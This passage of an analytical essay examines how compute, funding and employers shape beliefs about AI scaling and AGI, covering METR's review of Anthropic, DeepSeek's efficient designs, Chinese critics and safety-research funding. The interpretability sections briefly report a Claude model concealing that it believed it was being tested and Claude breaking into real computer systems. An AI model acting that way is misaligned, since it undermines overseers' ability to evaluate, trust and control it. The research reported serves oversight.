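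METR has reasons to be cautious about criticising Anthropic, but also some record of independence. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Yet in May 2026 METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

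Anthropic has described its progress differently to different audiences. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold in an amended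 S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about itself a month earlier. The first finding on automated research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to The News International, the report says that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and that the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. This was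 the older explanation of progress, which METR had largely ruled out for the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

A research team can use AI heavily for coding and still speed up only a little overall. If coding takes 20% of the team's time and AI makes it five times as fast, work that used to take 100 days takes 84, because the 80 days of planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results have not changed. The team is only 19% faster, and a company could easily miss a gain of that size among the other causes of progress.

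In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps people design, train and debug later models, so he did not strictly contradict the October report. Google also released several new models in the weeks between the two statements, so the situation may have changed. But the statements also served different purposes. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report would bring a model closer to the company's risk limits, while the same finding in an interview helps justify Alphabet's spending and suggests that Google is keeping up with its rivals.

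A company's financial interest does not always lead it to claim more progress, so readers cannot correct for that interest by discounting every claim of progress. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers combined would be consistent with Anthropic really accelerating faster than Google. It would also be consistent with METR's other explanations, and most of the evidence that might decide between them is in the passages that Anthropic removed.

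## Researchers with less compute

University researchers and Chinese AI companies read the same papers as OpenAI and Anthropic and can study many of the same models, but they have far fewer chips. If resources shape beliefs about the route to AGI, both groups should doubt the power of scale more than the richest companies do. The evidence is mixed. A 2025 survey, mostly of academics, found widespread doubt, while DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese company working under US export controls, shares its American rivals' belief in scale.

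### The gap between universities and companies

According to MIT Sloan, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far universities had fallen behind companies in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They used the number of weights in a model as a rough guide to the compute it required. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as universities' models. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson concluded that deep learning was pricing academics out. In Canada, for example, academic demand for graphics processors on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

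The number of weights has since become a poorer guide to compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, and many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Counting chips is more reliable. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, while companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands.

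By that standard DeepSeek has little compute, but it has far more than a university. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A university group with 16 of the same chips would need about 20 years to repeat it. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so academics can download and examine it, but they cannot train a model ten times larger to see what it would do.

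### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a study of the field's future that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 people responded (AAAI, 2025). About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research lab. About 20% were students. Just over half of the respondents were in North America, with about a fifth each in Asia and Europe.

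On one question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as a sign that most academics shared Yann LeCun's doubts about scaling up language models.

The figure covers everyone who answered, so it cannot show whether academics and company researchers disagree. If those who answered had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, 19% of them were corporate researchers. All of these researchers could be among the 24% who did not choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which would be striking evidence that beliefs follow resources. But 76% of each group could also have chosen one of those answers, which would be evidence against this.

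Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the share for AGI was between these, only about 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been the most likely to answer them.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. It could mean training bigger models on more text, or it could include the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already used to train models to reason. A respondent who expected AGI within a few years, but thought it would need one more new idea, could also have answered "unlikely". The answers therefore measure confidence in a method and are weak evidence of when respondents expected AGI to arrive.

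Respondents' theory of intelligence is clearer in the section on reasoning, where 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is surprisingly strong support for symbolic AI more than a decade after the ImageNet result. It may reflect who belongs to AAAI and who chose to answer questions about reasoning. The result fits the idea that people with little compute prefer theories that need less of it, but many of these researchers probably trained in symbolic methods long before the gap in compute opened.

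### Why academics and companies might disagree

Even a survey that found a large difference between the two groups would not show that compute caused it, because researchers choose where to work, and those who believe in scale have good reason to join companies that can afford it. Thompson and his colleagues found that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020.

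An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Of 100 new PhDs, 50 believe in scale and 50 doubt it. If 90% of the believers and 50% of the doubters join companies, the companies hire 45 believers and 25 doubters, and the universities keep 5 believers and 25 doubters. Believers make up 64% of the company recruits but 17% of those who stay in universities. Resources contribute to this selection effect because compute attracts the believers, but the effect is not evidence that owning chips changes anyone's judgment.

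Company researchers also have evidence that academics lack. They see models months before release, along with failed experiments that companies rarely publish. Anthropic's redactions from METR's 2026 study, for example, left outside readers with less information than Anthropic's own staff had. If the hidden evidence favours scale, insiders' greater confidence and academics' lesser confidence are both justified by what each group can see.

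The AAAI figure is also from early 2025, and academics may think differently now. Most respondents probably answered before they had much experience with models trained to reason, and all of them answered before the large gains on freelance work and mathematics in 2026. Those gains are evidence against the majority's view, but they do not refute it, because the companies had changed their approach as well as scaling it up.

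### Two researchers who left

LeCun, like Ilya Sutskever, had access to enormous amounts of compute and to private results. His access to these at Meta did not persuade him that language models would lead to AGI. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised more than $1 billion in early 2026. It is working on world models, systems that learn, largely from video and other sensor data, to predict how their surroundings will change. Such a system predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than every pixel. For example, it might predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall, without predicting how each fragment will land.

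Sutskever's opinion of scaling changed. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton credits him with the intuition that scale would cure some of the models' faults. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He did not think that a hundred times more compute would transform AI by itself.

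He reached this position after working at the company perhaps most committed to scale, so inside knowledge does not always strengthen belief in scaling. The position also suits his new circumstances. Three billion dollars is a lot for research but far less than OpenAI or Google can spend, and a company that cannot win by scale needs investors to believe that ideas matter more. Safe Superintelligence announced at its founding that it would release no product before superintelligence, so outsiders cannot check whether its ideas work.

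Both departures also changed the range of opinion inside the companies. When prominent doubters of scale leave, the remaining staff favour scale more on average, and new recruits hear fewer objections. People could then overestimate how much of the staff's agreement comes from the evidence.

### How DeepSeek used fewer chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. To comply with the rules, Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips than the standard version. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they matched each design decision to the limits of the hardware.

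Their most important saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects, and training determines what each one does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of the company's largest model, V4-Pro, from which the saving can be worked out:

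1. The model has 61 layers. Each has 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses.
2. An expert has about 66 million weights. The 385 experts in a layer therefore have about 25 billion, and those in all 61 layers have about 1.55 trillion.
3. In each layer, a token goes to six of the 384 experts and to the shared one. It uses 7 × 66 million weights, or about 460 million, which comes to about 28 billion over 61 layers.
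4. Every token also uses the parts of the model outside the experts. This brings the total to 49 billion weights out of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it can store as much as a very large network while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, takes 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many.

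DeepSeek also saved memory. While a language model writes, it stores a summary of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses these summaries, so it stores only 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the weights need.

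Export controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make these savings, but they do not explain its choice of mixture of experts very well. Google had trained such language models since 2017, with no shortage of chips. The design also depends heavily on fast connections because tokens must constantly travel between experts on different chips, and the H800 lacks such connections. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the links in their example system limit V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, while the much faster links in one of Nvidia's newer systems could in theory allow about 1,200. The design therefore suits rich companies at least as well as poor ones. DeepSeek's shortage shows more clearly in how hard its engineers worked to hide delays, by having the chips calculate for one batch of tokens while they exchange data for another.

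*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 with the 30.84 million that Llama 3.1 needed on better chips, and argues that AI could keep improving through better methods even if compute stopped growing. The comparison probably exaggerates what DeepSeek did with little compute, because the figure for V3 covers only the final training run and not the earlier experiments that led to the design. Chinese companies have also trained models on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and so have benefited from compute they did not pay for.

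### DeepSeek's belief in scale

DeepSeek still favored scaling despite its shortage of chips. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's scaling laws as evidence of "the pivotal role of scaling". In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company attributed its model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less compute in training, and said it planned to use more. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had already said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

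The company then carried out its plan. V3 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro used 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion, so its training took about three times as much compute.

DeepSeek's own results gave it some reason to want more compute. It trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, with nearly the same methods and almost as much text as V4-Pro but about a quarter of the compute. Before the final stages of training, Pro scored much higher than Flash on two tests of factual knowledge (55% to 30% and 63% to 34%), but only slightly higher on a programming test (59% to 57%). This is unusually direct evidence about scale, because the same company changed little except the size of the model. It is much stronger evidence that scale increases a model's knowledge than that scale increases its intelligence in general.

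DeepSeek is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that people with little compute come to think it unimportant. A shortage may even make compute seem more important to them. Engineers who work around a lack of chips every day see what more chips would allow, and a company that trails its rivals would rather blame an export ban than its own methods. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimated that it trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

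### Zhu Songchun and the Chinese critics

Other Chinese researchers do reject scale as the route to AGI. The best known is Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He describes language models as "big data, small task", because they learn from trillions of tokens for one simple task, predicting the next token. He wants the reverse, "small data, big task", in which a system learns from few examples to handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones it sets itself. People learn language from far less data than these models do. A person who took in 30,000 words a day would need more than two million years to get through the text that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

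Zhu thinks such a system needs a cognitive architecture, a built-in structure for reasoning about causes and pursuing goals, and that values should drive its learning. His institute's test of general intelligence covers vision, language, movement and learning, as well as whether the system follows personal and social values. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon.

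Export controls cannot have produced Zhu's theory. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) reports that Zhu's institute opened in 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and the national science ministry, two years before the first restrictions on AI chips. Zhu had previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the Pentagon funded some of his work. The controls may have made officials more willing to listen to him, since a theory that needs little data and compute is attractive to a country that has trouble buying chips.

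Hannas and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected similar criticism from other leading Chinese scientists, only some of whom reject scaling. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects scaling to keep working but thinks AGI will also need a body and ideas from the brain. Tang Jie, the founder of the language-model company Zhipu, takes a similar view and said that the scaling law "still has a long way to go".

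The CSET researchers also searched for Chinese papers since 2021 that mentioned both AGI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as irrelevant, and chose 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general. This method can show that such work exists, but not how common it is, and the researchers did not run a matching search of American papers. Someone who believes in language models would also work on their faults. Tang and Yang Zhilin co-wrote one of the 24 papers, which is about controlling the text that language models produce. Yang later founded Moonshot, another of China's leading language-model companies.

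Hannas and colleagues note that the criticism resembles Western criticism, because scientists in both countries face the same problems and talk to each other. They do not attribute it to a shortage of chips. In their view, China differs because the state pays for several approaches at once, while companies with a financial interest in language models dominate the American debate. They also suggest that Zhu's emphasis on values appeals to officials because they want a system that is easier to control than a language model. If so, funders are influencing theory, but for reasons that have little to do with compute.

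Chinese policy supports large models as well as the critics' alternatives. In a 2023 plan, Beijing's city government listed five tasks for general AI. Four concerned large models, and the fifth was to explore new paths, including robots and brain-like systems. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that large models still accounted for a significant part of China's AI investment. The Chinese term for AGI also makes any comparison somewhat uncertain. In a note to a translation of one of Zhu's essays, CSET explains that Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not for AI that resembles human thought. Someone could believe that scale will produce broadly capable AI and still doubt that it will produce AI that resembles human thought.

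### Tighter controls in late 2026

The shortage worsened in the autumn of 2026. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Chinese companies had kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and distilling American models. In November the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. The journalist Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

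If a shortage of compute leads researchers to doubt scaling, more Chinese companies should now start to express that doubt. One early sign came in May, before the new restrictions, when the Caixin commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) declared that brute-force AI was "hitting a wall" and that leading researchers were quietly abandoning the scaling laws. But DeepSeek had greatly increased its training compute for V4, and it has responded to the shortage by looking for more chips. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected the first deliveries from Huawei as early as the last quarter of the year. In November TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese press report that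 the company would use them for its next model.

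## AI safety researchers and their own resources

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by escaping human control. In the early 2000s only a few people worked on this, with small budgets and hardly any compute, and they mostly pictured AGI as an idealised reasoner. By 2026 many safety researchers worked at the companies that build the largest models, and they pictured AGI as a descendant of those models. Their new resources may not be the only reason for this change, because AI changed over the same period. Once language models could write programs and prove theorems, even a researcher with no money had good reason to think about them.

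### Idealised reasoners on a small budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. They first planned to build AGI, but Yudkowsky soon came to believe that a badly designed AGI could destroy humanity. By the mid-2010s, MIRI had a handful of researchers and spent one or two million dollars a year. Its researchers used logic and mathematics to study reasoners with unlimited computing power.

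One of their problems concerns an AI that wants to build a cleverer successor. Suppose the first AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and gives its successor the same rule. It can't foresee everything a cleverer machine will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only after proving that it is safe.
2. Anything the successor proves is true.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

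If both machines use the same system of proof, step 2 requires that system to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. A system that could prove step 2 in general could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. The first AI could safely trust a successor with a weaker system of proof, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. A faster computer would not remove this difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

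Nate Soares, MIRI's director, explained the institute's methods in a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*. He argued that people do not yet understand a problem if they cannot say how they would solve it with unlimited computing power. His example was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and later programs approximated this method. MIRI also wanted to work on questions that universities and companies were neglecting.

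MIRI could have afforded to study neural networks, though such reasons are convenient for a group without computers. The winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest had needed only two graphics cards. In 2016 MIRI published a second research agenda, on machine learning, but made little progress on it after two of its main researchers left. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave the institute about $15.6 million, but it still did not experiment on large models. It later tried to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

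MIRI kept its picture of AGI after it was no longer short of money, so its staff are a better explanation for that picture than its lack of money. The institute recruited many of its researchers through workshops for mathematicians, and people who are good at logic are likely to notice the logical problems first.

### Christiano's case for existing methods

Paul Christiano had similar training. As a student of theoretical computer science, he worked with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on a related problem in logic. But in his November 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, he argued that safety researchers should study systems built from methods that already existed.

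Christiano thought that researchers might reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case AGI could arrive fairly soon, leaving little time to prepare. Existing methods also gave safety researchers something definite to study and let them find their mistakes through experiments.

The last reason for choosing a subject is partly that it can be studied, which is sensible but is not evidence about how AGI will arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will come from existing methods. A year of experiments on current systems yields 10 units of progress if it does and 1 unit if it does not, while a year of general theory yields 3 units either way. The experiments yield 3.7 units on average (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1), so the researcher should do them even while expecting AGI to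 come from other methods. A newcomer who sees the whole field studying language models could easily conclude that everyone in it expects language models to become AGI.

Christiano joined OpenAI soon after publishing the essay, and in 2017 he and colleagues there and at DeepMind tested a way to teach a system a goal that nobody can write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A neural network learned to give each clip a score, r, so that the scores predicted the person's choices:

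P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If clip A scores 2 points higher than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 88%. The robot then learned by reinforcement to move in ways that earned high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

This experiment needed little compute, but applying the method to language needed a large model. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained partly on such comparisons, to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Few organisations outside the big companies could have run that test. Safety researchers who wanted to do such work therefore had a strong reason to join a company, whatever they thought of its plans.

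Christiano had access to large models at OpenAI, but he left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit where he returned to theory.

### Looking inside networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network reaches its answers. They need its weights, which the leading companies keep secret for their best models. Researchers outside those companies have mostly studied models that anyone can download, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million weights. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, was an early favourite.

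In InceptionV1 researchers found single units that responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores several concepts in overlapping patterns. Two units can hold three concepts in this way:

- Concept A sets the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87).
- To test for a concept, multiply the units' values by that concept's two numbers, add the results and replace a negative total with zero.
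- If only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and zero for B and C, which is correct.
- If A and B are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives only 0.5 for each.

A network can represent three concepts with shared units. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but a single unit may then respond to all three. Many researchers concluded that they could not understand a network by studying its units one at a time, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied the second network instead.

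In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread InceptionV1. He blames the tangled units in its later layers mainly on faults in the network's design, and says weak research tools made the problem look worse. After he added more modern design features, without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the units in the last layer, where he had once been able to interpret almost none. If he is right, researchers mistook the peculiarities of a convenient network for a general fact about how networks learn. This would be close to Gigerenzer's claim that tools suggest theories. But Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that would benefit if networks were easy to interpret.

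Researchers at Anthropic, a well-funded company, made the best-known case for superposition in 2022. They chose to study tiny networks because they could work out exactly what these networks were doing. A lack of money therefore does not explain the theory's success.

Newer methods depend more on access. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and a second copy to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered values are close to the originals. It does not require the descriptions to be true, but in tests they became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released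 Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Anthropic has published the training code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can use the method, but not on Claude.

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was a full account of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The full account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well enough for Anthropic to base some of its monitoring on it. The team also had new demands on its time. Recent models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning revealed less. Claude had also broken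 into real computer systems, and the causes needed investigating.

Lindsey's reasons are good scientific and practical ones, and they also show how an employer influences research. Anthropic needs to monitor the models it sells and explain their misbehaviour in public, whereas a complete theory of neural networks might not help it for years. The reasons concern the company's own models and incidents, which a university group would not have had to deal with.

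Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith, 2025) describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems that suited the team's comparative advantage. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said one of his influences was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested. The fact that two rival companies reached the same conclusion is some evidence that the older programme had stalled, but the evidence is weakened because the teams read each other's work and both have to keep new models safe. Cammarata, who doesn't work for a company that sells a leading chatbot, instead became more hopeful about fully understanding networks.

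### Funders, employers and friends

A few wealthy donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) estimates that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and another major donor to safety research, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

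Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that such ties helped form a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members met on web forums, used the same career advisers, made forecasts, published research and ran prize competitions. Many had come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A student might discover the subject on a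 forum, win a prize for an essay about it, receive a grant, and later judge other people's essays. This process could favor people who share the community's beliefs. The same would happen if those beliefs were correct, so it is a reason to examine the arguments rather than reject them.

Open Philanthropy made some effort to test its assumptions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining a team there in 2019 that studied the main beliefs behind its priorities. One summary of these beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its opinion. Yet the people checking the beliefs worked for the organisation that held them, and their team would have had much less reason to exist if they had concluded that AI posed little danger. Carlsmith later joined Anthropic, as Karnofsky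 had.

Open Philanthropy's own taste in methods was only one influence on its grants. When it made its first general grant to MIRI, of $500,000 in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about the research. A year later it gave $3.75 million, partly because an outside machine learning expert had praised MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Companies have since become much richer than these donors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts DeepMind's total spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing costs of its Gemini models. Only part of that went to safety, but even 1% would be several times MIRI's yearly budget in the mid-2010s. Researchers also move easily between employers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind,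 several nonprofits and universities such as MIT. Bilal Chughtai, one of the lead authors, was then at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. By December he had co-authored the Google DeepMind team's statement.

People inside AI companies hold different beliefs from people outside them. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, 91% of the company's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The survey covers staff in general, not just safety researchers, and cannot separate the effects of recruitment, inside knowledge and financial interest. Few people want to believe that a machine will soon do most of their job, so wishful thinking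 is a poor explanation of the staff's answers unless the value of their shares makes up for that prospect.

### A forecast that depends on one company

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over this research in 2027. The group has no frontier models of its own, so it depends on what companies and outside evaluators publish.

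Its forecast of August 2026 shows how much the choice of evidence matters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones. The simplest version starts with uplift, u, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI's help. It assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months and that the milestone arrives when uplift reaches 20. The wait in months is then:

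d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give a wait of about 21 months. In an Anthropic survey in April, staff put their uplift at 4 on average, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. With those figures, the wait is about nine months. An earlier METR experiment found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought this was an underestimate because keen AI users had been less willing to take part. With that figure and a doubling time of 5 months, the wait is nearly four years.

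The forecasters thought that Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift. They pointed out that a constant bias would not much affect the estimated doubling time. It would still make the milestone seem closer, however. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen figures that confirmed their existing views, but said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

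In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

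METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive model in August had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They looked for faults in the model, but a surprise of that size is also a reason to doubt the measurement. At the low end of METR's range, an overall figure of 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. One of the group's own calculations had assumed the same contribution for May, so in that case it may not have increased since then.

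Lifland and colleagues used several other methods, whose central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. These results are not independent confirmations. One method extended a graph that Anthropic had published about how much of its research AI was doing, and another used people's reports of their own uplift. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers regularly publish figures on automated research, oversight and compute use, and gives the company's own. This openness is useful, but a forecast for the whole industry can become largely a forecast about the company that publishes the most. Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier.

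Other forecasters responded to the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Christiano warned in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI able to replace human researchers would probably not arrive in 2027. He also complained that people reacting to METR should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If many experts shorten their forecasts after reading one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

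The AI Futures Project has an interest in alarming forecasts, since it wants an international agreement to slow AI development and a distant danger attracts less attention. Its record suggests that it also revises its forecasts in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. The group also said in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it gave only a little weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated research soon, because many others disagreed.

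### Beliefs that came before the salary

Many safety researchers held their views before anyone paid them well for it. Yudkowsky was warning about AGI when hardly anyone took the subject seriously. Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026 a year before OpenAI hired him, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario. While Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, he could not speculate freely in public, and a promised sequel to the forecast never appeared.

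This is good evidence that salaries did not create these people's beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because companies and donors could choose whom to support among people with many different views. It also leaves open whether these people would have kept their beliefs in the face of contrary evidence without the salary, since a salary can give someone a strong reason not to reconsider a conclusion they reached honestly years earlier.

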